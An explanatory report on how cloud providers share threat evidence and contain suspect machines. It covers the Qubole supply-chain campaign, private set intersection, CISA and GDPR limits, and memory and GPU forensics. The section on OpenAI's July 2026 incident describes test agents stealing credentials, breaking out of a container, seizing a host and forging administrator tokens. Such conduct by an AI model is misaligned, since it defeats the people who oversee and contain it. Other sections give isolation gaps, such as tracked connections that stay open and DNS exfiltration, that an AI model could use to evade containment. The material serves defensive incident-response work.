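The members have reportedly used the forum against misuse of their own services. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese developers who copied their models. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to people linked to Alibaba ran from April to June, so this sharing evidently didn't prevent it, but it may have helped Anthropic detect it.

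### The Qubole campaign

In October 2026 an intruder used credentials from the account of Qubole, a data analysis platform, to enter the AWS accounts of many of its customers. Qubole asks customers to create a *role* in their AWS account, a set of permissions that Qubole's own account can use. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) report in *Trusted by Default*, published by Wiz, that every request they attributed to the intruder included the extra code that AWS recommends for such roles, and that every request succeeded.

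| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | The intruder starts using customers' roles, from an address of the VPN company Mullvad |
| 15 October | Most activity moves to a server rented from the hosting company OVH |
| 18 October | The intruder adds another Qubole identity and another Mullvad address, and enters several customers' accounts in quick succession |
| 26 October | Last observed activity |
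| 9 November | Wiz and the data security firm Sentra publish their findings |

A customer looking only at its own account would have seen a known supplier logging in with the right code. Sentra saw the same activity at several of its customers, recognised it as one campaign and told Wiz, which investigated with Sentra and Mandiant. Sentra's *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026) says the firm uncovered the attack in less than 24 hours, which is probably the length of its investigation rather than the time since the first theft. Sentra sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that it can detect attacks a single customer would miss.

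The thefts happened much faster than the sharing of evidence about them. According to Sentra, the intruder entered each role in about a second and read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes. The public warning came 26 days after the first entry and 14 days after the last observed activity. Sentra counts more than a dozen hacked organisations in one place and dozens of affected customers in another. *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) uses the lower figure.

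Wiz published the intruder's addresses, the two Qubole identities, the naming pattern of the intruder's sessions and the hash of a file on the OVH server. Wiz saw no one but the intruder use one of the identities, so a customer could block it with little risk. The other also carried Qubole's legitimate traffic, so blocking it could have interrupted the service. Customers could distinguish the intruder's traffic from Qubole's by source, because Qubole's came from AWS machines.

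Other customers could then search their own logs. AWS's default control-plane log would keep the entries for 14 October until 12 January 2027, but Morrow and colleagues warn that it doesn't record which files somebody downloaded. A customer who had not turned on the optional logs could learn that the intruder had entered, but might not be able to tell what was taken.

AWS had handled all the requests, so it could in principle have noticed one supplier's account suddenly using long-dormant roles at many customers. AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*, a Russian report based on BleepingComputer's, includes a comment from AWS that its services had worked normally and that the credentials belonged to a third party. OVH would have had the account and payment records for the rented server, which an investigator could have used to look for the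 same customer at other hosting companies.

### Finding matches without revealing customers

Suppose two providers want to know whether the same payment card appears in both their records, without showing each other any other cards. They could exchange hashes. This works well for a weights file or an SSH key, which nobody can guess, but hashing doesn't hide data that has few possible values. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers. A GPU that calculates 10 billion hashes a second could hash every phone number in a second, then match the results against the exchanged hashes to recover the numbers.

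Hashed card numbers are not much harder to guess. If the first six of a card's 16 digits identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, only a billion combinations remain for that issuer. The providers could mix a shared secret into each hash, which would stop outsiders from guessing the numbers but not the providers themselves.

*Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. In one version, each provider raises a number to a secret power, divides the result by a large prime number and keeps the remainder. This calculation is easy to do but impractical to reverse.

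This example uses the prime 47, which is far too small for real use. Provider A has cards X and Y and the secret power 3. Provider B has cards Y and Z and the secret power 5. Both use the same public rule to turn cards into numbers, which gives 7 for X, 17 for Y and 21 for Z.

1. A raises 7 and 17 to the power of 3 and sends B the remainders, 14 and 25.
2. B raises these to the power of 5 and returns the remainders, 3 and 12, in the same order.
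3. B raises its own numbers, 17 and 21, to the power of 5 and sends A the remainders, 34 and 36.
4. A raises these to the power of 3 and gets 12 and 32.
5. A sees 12 in both results. It was the second number B returned, so A knows that B also has card Y.

The method works because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Both (17³)⁵ and (17⁵)³ equal 17¹⁵. A learns that B has one other card but can't tell which. B learns only how many cards A checked, unless A tells it about the match.

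The calculation is practical at a provider's scale. If A checks ten cards against B's million and a computer can process 10,000 numbers a second, each provider can finish in less than two minutes. At 32 bytes per number, B sends about 32 megabytes. Google has used a related method since 2019 to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords.

A dishonest provider could still put millions of guessed phone numbers on its list and learn which ones belong to the other provider's customers. The providers would need to limit the length of each list, and perhaps require a case number for each entry. The method also finds only exact matches, so it is poorly suited to comparing behaviour patterns. Even a correct match can link accounts with different operators, for example if a thief uses a card at one provider while its owner uses it at the other.

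### What American law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats with the government and with each other, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. It limits their liability for doing so and protects them from antitrust claims. It also exempts the information from public-records requests and restricts how regulators can use it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

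The Act has lapsed twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress extended it on 12 November through 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. The renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September moved the expiry to 11 December 2026, which was still the date on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

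A longer extension is uncertain. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version after a vote to open debate failed 50–46 in July.

Companies could still legally share information during the lapses, but without the Act's protections (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset*). An executive quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) says some organisations, which he doesn't name, paused sharing entirely until the protections returned.

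Even when it is in force, the Act covers only part of what a provider might want to share about an AI system. It protects the exchange of indicators for a cybersecurity purpose, and companies must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The address of a machine attacking a hospital should qualify. Evidence that a customer has split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold probably would not, because the customer hasn't attacked anyone's computers. The Act also doesn't permit companies to exchange customer lists or boycott a customer together.

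In 2023, Egan and Heim asked the US government for guidance on how cloud providers could share information about customers without breaking antitrust law. They thought customers would evade their proposed identity checks unless providers cooperated.

### Limits in the European Union

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats an IP address as personal data if the company holding it has lawful means of identifying the person behind it. A provider can still share addresses and account details to protect networks, because the law recognises network protection as a legitimate interest. It must share no more than it needs and weigh that interest against the customer's rights. A shared blacklist of suspected criminals is riskier, because the GDPR restricts private records of criminal offences.

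Private set intersection helps a provider share less data, but the provider must still treat its own customer list as personal data. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymized data might not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. That could make it easier for providers to receive each other's scrambled lists, but it doesn't settle whether the data is personal for a provider that finds a match.

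The EU's NIS2 directive on network security requires governments to let companies, including cloud providers, exchange indicators voluntarily. The companies must still comply with competition law. If rival providers told one another how many accelerators each customer was buying, they could use the information to divide up the market. An agreement to refuse the same customer could amount to a boycott. It is safer for each provider to receive the evidence and decide for itself whether to serve the customer.

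### Why providers hold back

Providers fear lawsuits from customers they wrongly accuse. A provider can reduce that risk by sharing what it observed, such as an address and a time, and leaving out its opinion of the customer. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that companies need clearer legal frameworks and protections before they will share more. This argument is fair for AI incidents outside the 2015 Act, but it doesn't explain why companies withhold ordinary attack indicators that the Act covers.

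A provider may also be reluctant to tell competitors that somebody broke into its systems. Read and McCarthy noted that three companies had disclosed incidents from the October attacks on AI platforms by early November but had not yet shared any indicators. A sharing centre can hide which provider supplied a record, but a detailed record may still reveal the source. Companies also need time to check their findings, because a wrong indicator can waste other providers' time or lead them to cut off innocent customers.

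Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If an operator learns that providers are looking for its SSH key, it can replace the key. A provider can limit this risk by sending the key's hash to a few companies during the investigation and publishing it only after they have acted. But the operator could move to a GPU cloud outside that group before that cloud gets the warning.

A stronger objection, from customers, is that one provider's mistake could cut them off everywhere. If AWS had automatically copied Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway, Railway would have had to persuade both companies to restore its service. Providers can limit the damage by making shared records expire, sending corrections to every recipient, and checking their own evidence before suspending anyone. However, an attack may continue while a provider checks its evidence.

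## Cutting off a machine while keeping the evidence

A provider can quarantine a suspected machine while still checking a warning. The customer can then have the machine back if the warning was wrong, or investigators can examine it if the warning was right. The order of the steps matters because some destroy evidence that others are meant to collect.

### The steps and the reasons for their order

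1. Record the machine's identifier, address, image, launch time, firewall rules and attached disks. This takes seconds, and later steps change several of these details.
2. Stop automatic replacement and deletion. Many customers use software that starts a new machine whenever one fails, and a quarantined machine looks like a failed one. The responder takes the machine out of that group, lowers the group's target size, and turns off any setting that would delete the disks at shutdown.
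3. Block the network. This should end the attack and stop the program from receiving instructions or sending its files elsewhere.
4. Revoke the machine's credentials. The program may already have sent them to another machine, where blocking the first machine's network has no effect.
5. Capture the memory, which holds the running programs, open connections and encryption keys. It changes constantly and disappears at shutdown.
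6. Take a snapshot, or point-in-time copy, of each disk. Disks change more slowly than memory, and many survive a shutdown.
7. Calculate a hash of each copy, put the copies in read-only storage, and record everyone who handles them. A matching hash later shows that nobody has altered the copy, but not that it was accurate in the first place.

AWS's incident response guide instead puts the disk snapshot and memory capture before the network block. An automated version, described in AWS's *Architecture overview*, copies memory and disks in parallel and isolates the machine once it has the memory. Copying first preserves more evidence, since programs react when they lose their connections, but it lets an attack continue in the meantime.

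AWS's advice is for customers, whose tools for copying memory run inside the suspect machine and need a connection to send the copy out. Kauffman and Jakubowski's *Automate incident response and forensics* describes AWS scripts that may also have to download missing software to that machine from the internet. A provider that can pause the machine from outside can stop the attack without losing the contents of its memory.

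Kauffman and Jakubowski recommend keeping the evidence in a separate account, partly because an intruder may have used up the hacked account's quota, leaving investigators unable to start a machine there. They say their scripts aren't meant to produce evidence for a court and work only on Linux machines with x86 processors. The scripts therefore won't work on NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, which have Arm processors.

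### Pausing, isolating, stopping and deleting

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine by no longer giving it processor time. The table compares this with the other ways to cut off a machine.

| Action | Memory | Local disk | Network disk | Can the customer resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Kept, frozen | Kept, frozen | Kept, frozen | Yes, though outside connections may have timed out |
| Isolate | Kept, still changing | Kept, still changing | Kept, still changing | Yes |
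| Stop | Lost | Usually lost | Kept | Yes, but only from what was on the network disk |
| Delete | Lost | Lost | Lost or kept, depending on the settings | Only from a backup or a surviving disk |

Customers often store training data and recently saved models on a GPU machine's local disks, so losing those disks can be serious. AWS's disk snapshots don't cover local disks. The fallback in its guide is to copy files from inside the running machine, which alters some of the evidence.

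Responders can also stop a machine without meaning to. Some customers prepare a separate network for suspect machines, but AWS can't move a running instance into it, so the responder has to shut the instance down and relaunch it there, which erases the memory.

### Connections that stay open

On AWS, the usual way to isolate an instance is to change its *security group*, a set of firewall rules for that machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* warns that this may not interrupt existing connections. AWS tracks many connections so that it can let replies through, and it keeps allowing traffic on a tracked connection until the connection times out.

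The default timeout is 350 seconds on AWS's newest generation of machines, except those with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. On those and all older machines, it is 432,000 seconds, or five days. The timeout counts only idle time, so an agent that contacts its controller once a minute could stay connected indefinitely after a responder tries to isolate it.

AWS published an automated quarantine script that moves the instance into a security group with no rules. This blocks new connections but would leave tracked ones running.

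A responder can cut every connection at once with a network access control list, a set of firewall rules for a whole section of the network, but this also affects every other machine in that section. An answer on AWS's help site, *How to isolate an EC2 instance?*, suggests a way to cut off only one machine. The responder applies a security group that allows all traffic, which makes AWS stop tracking the machine's connections, and then deletes the group's rules, which ends those connections. But AWS always tracks connections through certain equipment, including the gateways that many machines use to reach the internet, so this method probably doesn't end those.

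Security groups also don't block requests to AWS's own domain name service, which looks up the address for a website's name. Programs can send out small amounts of data by hiding it in the names they look up. AWS sells a separate firewall for these requests.

Other providers have different gaps. According to Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, changing the rules clears existing connections that came from outside but not persistent ones that the machine opened. An agent usually opens its own connections, so changing the rules can leave open the ones a responder most wants to stop.

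### Credentials that outlive the machine

An instance on AWS can receive temporary credentials for the customer's other services. They expire, usually within hours, but until then they work from any computer that has a copy. Deleting the instance or removing its role doesn't cancel them. The responder has to add a rule that rejects credentials issued before a given time, which also interrupts other machines with the same role until they get new ones. According to AWS's guide, a responder can reactivate a deactivated long-term key but can't recover a deleted one, so deactivation is safer if the key might belong to an innocent customer.

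Revoking credentials achieves little if the intruder can make new ones. OpenAI reports that on 19 July 2026, agents in one of its tests found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable cache. The later agents used one of the keys to forge an administrator's token, which the server accepted. A responder has to replace the signing key to shut out such agents.

### Copying memory

A running machine changes its memory while a tool copies it. For example, a program might keep a list of stolen passwords in one part of memory and the list's location in another. If the program moves the list after the tool copies the location but before it copies the list, the copied location will be out of date. *A scenario based quality assessment of memory* (2025) says that an ideal copy would look as if it came from a frozen system, and that earlier researchers found inconsistencies in most of the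 copies they examined. Pausing a virtual machine freezes its memory so that a tool can copy it in that state.

*UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) notes that an attacker who controls the operating system can also tamper with a tool inside the machine or clean up the memory while the tool runs. Copying the memory through the hypervisor avoids this, unless the attacker controls the hypervisor too.

Vendors' figures for the whole process are vague. AWS says its quarantine script gathers in minutes what used to take hours or days by hand, and that its *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2* also gets the time "down to minutes". These claims can't hold for every machine, because copying time grows with the amount of memory. The table assumes steady copying speeds of 1 and 10 gigabytes a second.

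| Machine | Memory to copy | At 1 GB a second | At 10 GB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small virtual machine | 16 GB | 16 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Large virtual machine | 256 GB | 4 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Server with eight B200 GPUs, main memory only | 2,000 GB | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The same server, with GPU memory | 3,536 GB | 59 minutes | 6 minutes |

Disk snapshots are much faster. SANS, a security training organisation, says cloud snapshots take seconds whatever the size of the disk, because the provider doesn't have to copy all the data immediately. Copying a physical one-terabyte drive over USB 3.0 takes at least 40 minutes. If the customer manages the disk's encryption key, the investigator should quickly copy the snapshot and encrypt the copy with a different key, because the customer could disable the original key and make the snapshot unreadable.

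#### GPU memory

Ordinary memory-capture tools copy a machine's main memory but not its GPU memory, which holds most of a running model's weights. No standard forensic tool captures GPU memory, but engineers have built similar tools to protect long training jobs from hardware failures.

In *CRIUgpu*, Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025) extended CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a running program so that it can continue later. Their version blocks new instructions to the GPU and waits up to ten seconds by default for current work to finish. It then uses the GPU's driver to save the GPU's state together with the program's main memory. They tested it on several NVIDIA and AMD data-centre GPUs, with models of up to 8 billion weights.

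The tool has to run on the operating system that controls the GPU's driver. A provider could use it on containers that run on its own machines. If the provider has passed a whole GPU through to a customer's virtual machine, only someone inside that virtual machine can use the tool, and a hostile customer won't help.

#### What an investigator can learn from the copy

A good copy of memory can show which AI model was running, something the provider's business records can't. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from main and GPU memory and got them all running again. Their tests used common research datasets of images and film reviews.

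In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) also recovered the code that makes a model work. Their software correctly matched 21 customised models, including a version of Llama 3, to the public models they came from, even when the customisation was extensive. In one example, it picked out the model's 342 functions from 59,054 in memory.

This method works even if the weights are encrypted on disk, but it fails against confidential computing, because a copy taken from outside contains only ciphertext. It also depends on the copy being complete and untampered with, and on the model being written in Python with common software.

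The evidence store may contain a working copy of the system that the provider was trying to stop. If investigators can restart that copy, a thief who steals it can too, so the store needs at least as much protection as the original weights.

### What the customer can do and what the provider can do

| Task | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Block the network | Changes firewall rules, which may leave connections open | Drops all traffic at the host or network switch |
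| Freeze the machine | Usually can't, except by shutting it down | Pauses it through the hypervisor |
| Capture memory | Runs a tool inside the machine | Copies it through the hypervisor, if the system allows this |
| Keep local disks | Copies files before shutdown | Can keep the host out of use until someone has copied them |
| Prevent deletion | Turns on a protection that any administrator can turn off | Suspends the account's access to the control plane |

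The customer can examine a confidential machine more easily than the provider can, because the customer can run a capture tool inside it. The provider can't pause a bare-metal machine or read its memory from outside. It can disconnect the machine at the switch, which leaves the programs running, or turn off the power, which erases the memory.

An investigator who works through the customer's account has to trust every layer beneath it. In an early study, Dykstra and Sherman modelled these layers of trust and showed that two widely used forensic tools could retrieve memory and disk data from a rented machine. Investigators can therefore get useful evidence without the provider's help if the customer is honest. But only the provider can stop a customer who is the attacker from deleting the machine while investigators are still collecting evidence.

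### Hundreds of machines at once

If a suspect workload runs on 500 machines, isolating them one at a time at ten seconds each takes 83 minutes. Long before then, the workload may start replacements or copy itself elsewhere. The provider should therefore first stop the account from starting or deleting anything, then block network traffic to and from all the machines at once. Automation can do this, since AWS's forensics software works on groups of machines across several accounts and regions.

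Copying all the memory may be impractical. If each of the 500 machines has 2 terabytes of main memory, the total is a petabyte, which would take 2.8 hours to write to storage that accepts 100 gigabytes a second. The provider could copy a random sample instead, but if five of the machines hold the attack tools, a sample of 20 has only about a 19% chance of including any of them. Choosing the machines that contacted the victim, according to the flow records, would work much better.

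A large training job regularly saves copies of its model to storage that all its machines can reach, so isolating every machine leaves the model intact. Anyone who can still read that storage can download a copy and start it somewhere else. The responder has to preserve the storage and also block access to it, which may cause other workloads that use it to fail. Copies may also be in disk images, in backups, in accounts the customer has shared files with, or with other providers.

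### OpenAI's shutdown of July 2026

OpenAI had full access to the systems and no customer to consult when it tried to shut down its own agents after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its technical report gives the times.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents break out of a container and take control of the host |
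| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| Early on 20 July | Staff terminate six groups of containers that agents had created, disable 311 software repositories used for messages, and remove 22 administrator accounts |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down, and locked down the weights |
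| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to that model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff have found one more saved version of the model and shut it down |

The agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets the agents read included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might interfere with the evidence as well as the machines.

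Some evidence may have disappeared before staff began responding. OpenAI lists the deletion at 17:11 of containers and disks that agents had created, but does not say whether the agents or its staff deleted them. Staff later wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, which erases any evidence that has not been copied. Outside investigators may also want this evidence. Axios reported that in August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

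An earlier containment attempt had been too narrow because staff isolated the compromised software server but not the agents using it. On 5 July, staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server online early the next day, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, soon after the tests resumed.

OpenAI found the last known copy ten days after the alert and six days after it had reported the model family shut down. That copy received little traffic, so it would have been hard to notice in usage records. A cloud provider looking for the same model among its customers would not have had OpenAI's internal lists to start from.

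OpenAI has since moved the saved models to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and begun encrypting them with new keys. It is also building a tool to stop tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The tool is likely to miss a copy that isn't labelled correctly.

### Speed, evidence and the wrong customer

Pausing an ordinary virtual machine works well because it stops the attack and preserves the memory at the same time. Bare metal and confidential machines are harder to handle because capturing their memory requires a tool inside the running machine. If an attack costs its victims $125,000 an hour, spending 33 minutes copying 2 terabytes of memory before blocking the network adds about $69,000 of damage. A provider that can't pause such a machine should usually block the network first and accept losing some evidence.

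But evidence can also help end an attack. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the agents' stored files instead of preserving them, they might have taken longer to warn Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. A provider that immediately deletes a machine may similarly lose the address of the next machine or the key to another account.

The provider may also have identified the wrong customer. A mistaken pause can interrupt a hospital's service, and stopping a training job loses all the work since the last saved copy. Copying memory can also do harm, because an innocent customer's memory may contain passwords, medical records or valuable model weights, and the customer may never learn that they were copied.

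The weaker the evidence, the easier the measure should be to reverse. If the provider has only an address and a time, it can take disk snapshots, which don't interrupt the customer, and leave them unread while someone checks the flow records and the victim's time zone. If the attack is still going on, the provider can also pause the machine while it checks. It has little reason to delete anything before it knows whose machine it is, since pausing the machine prevents further harm just as well.
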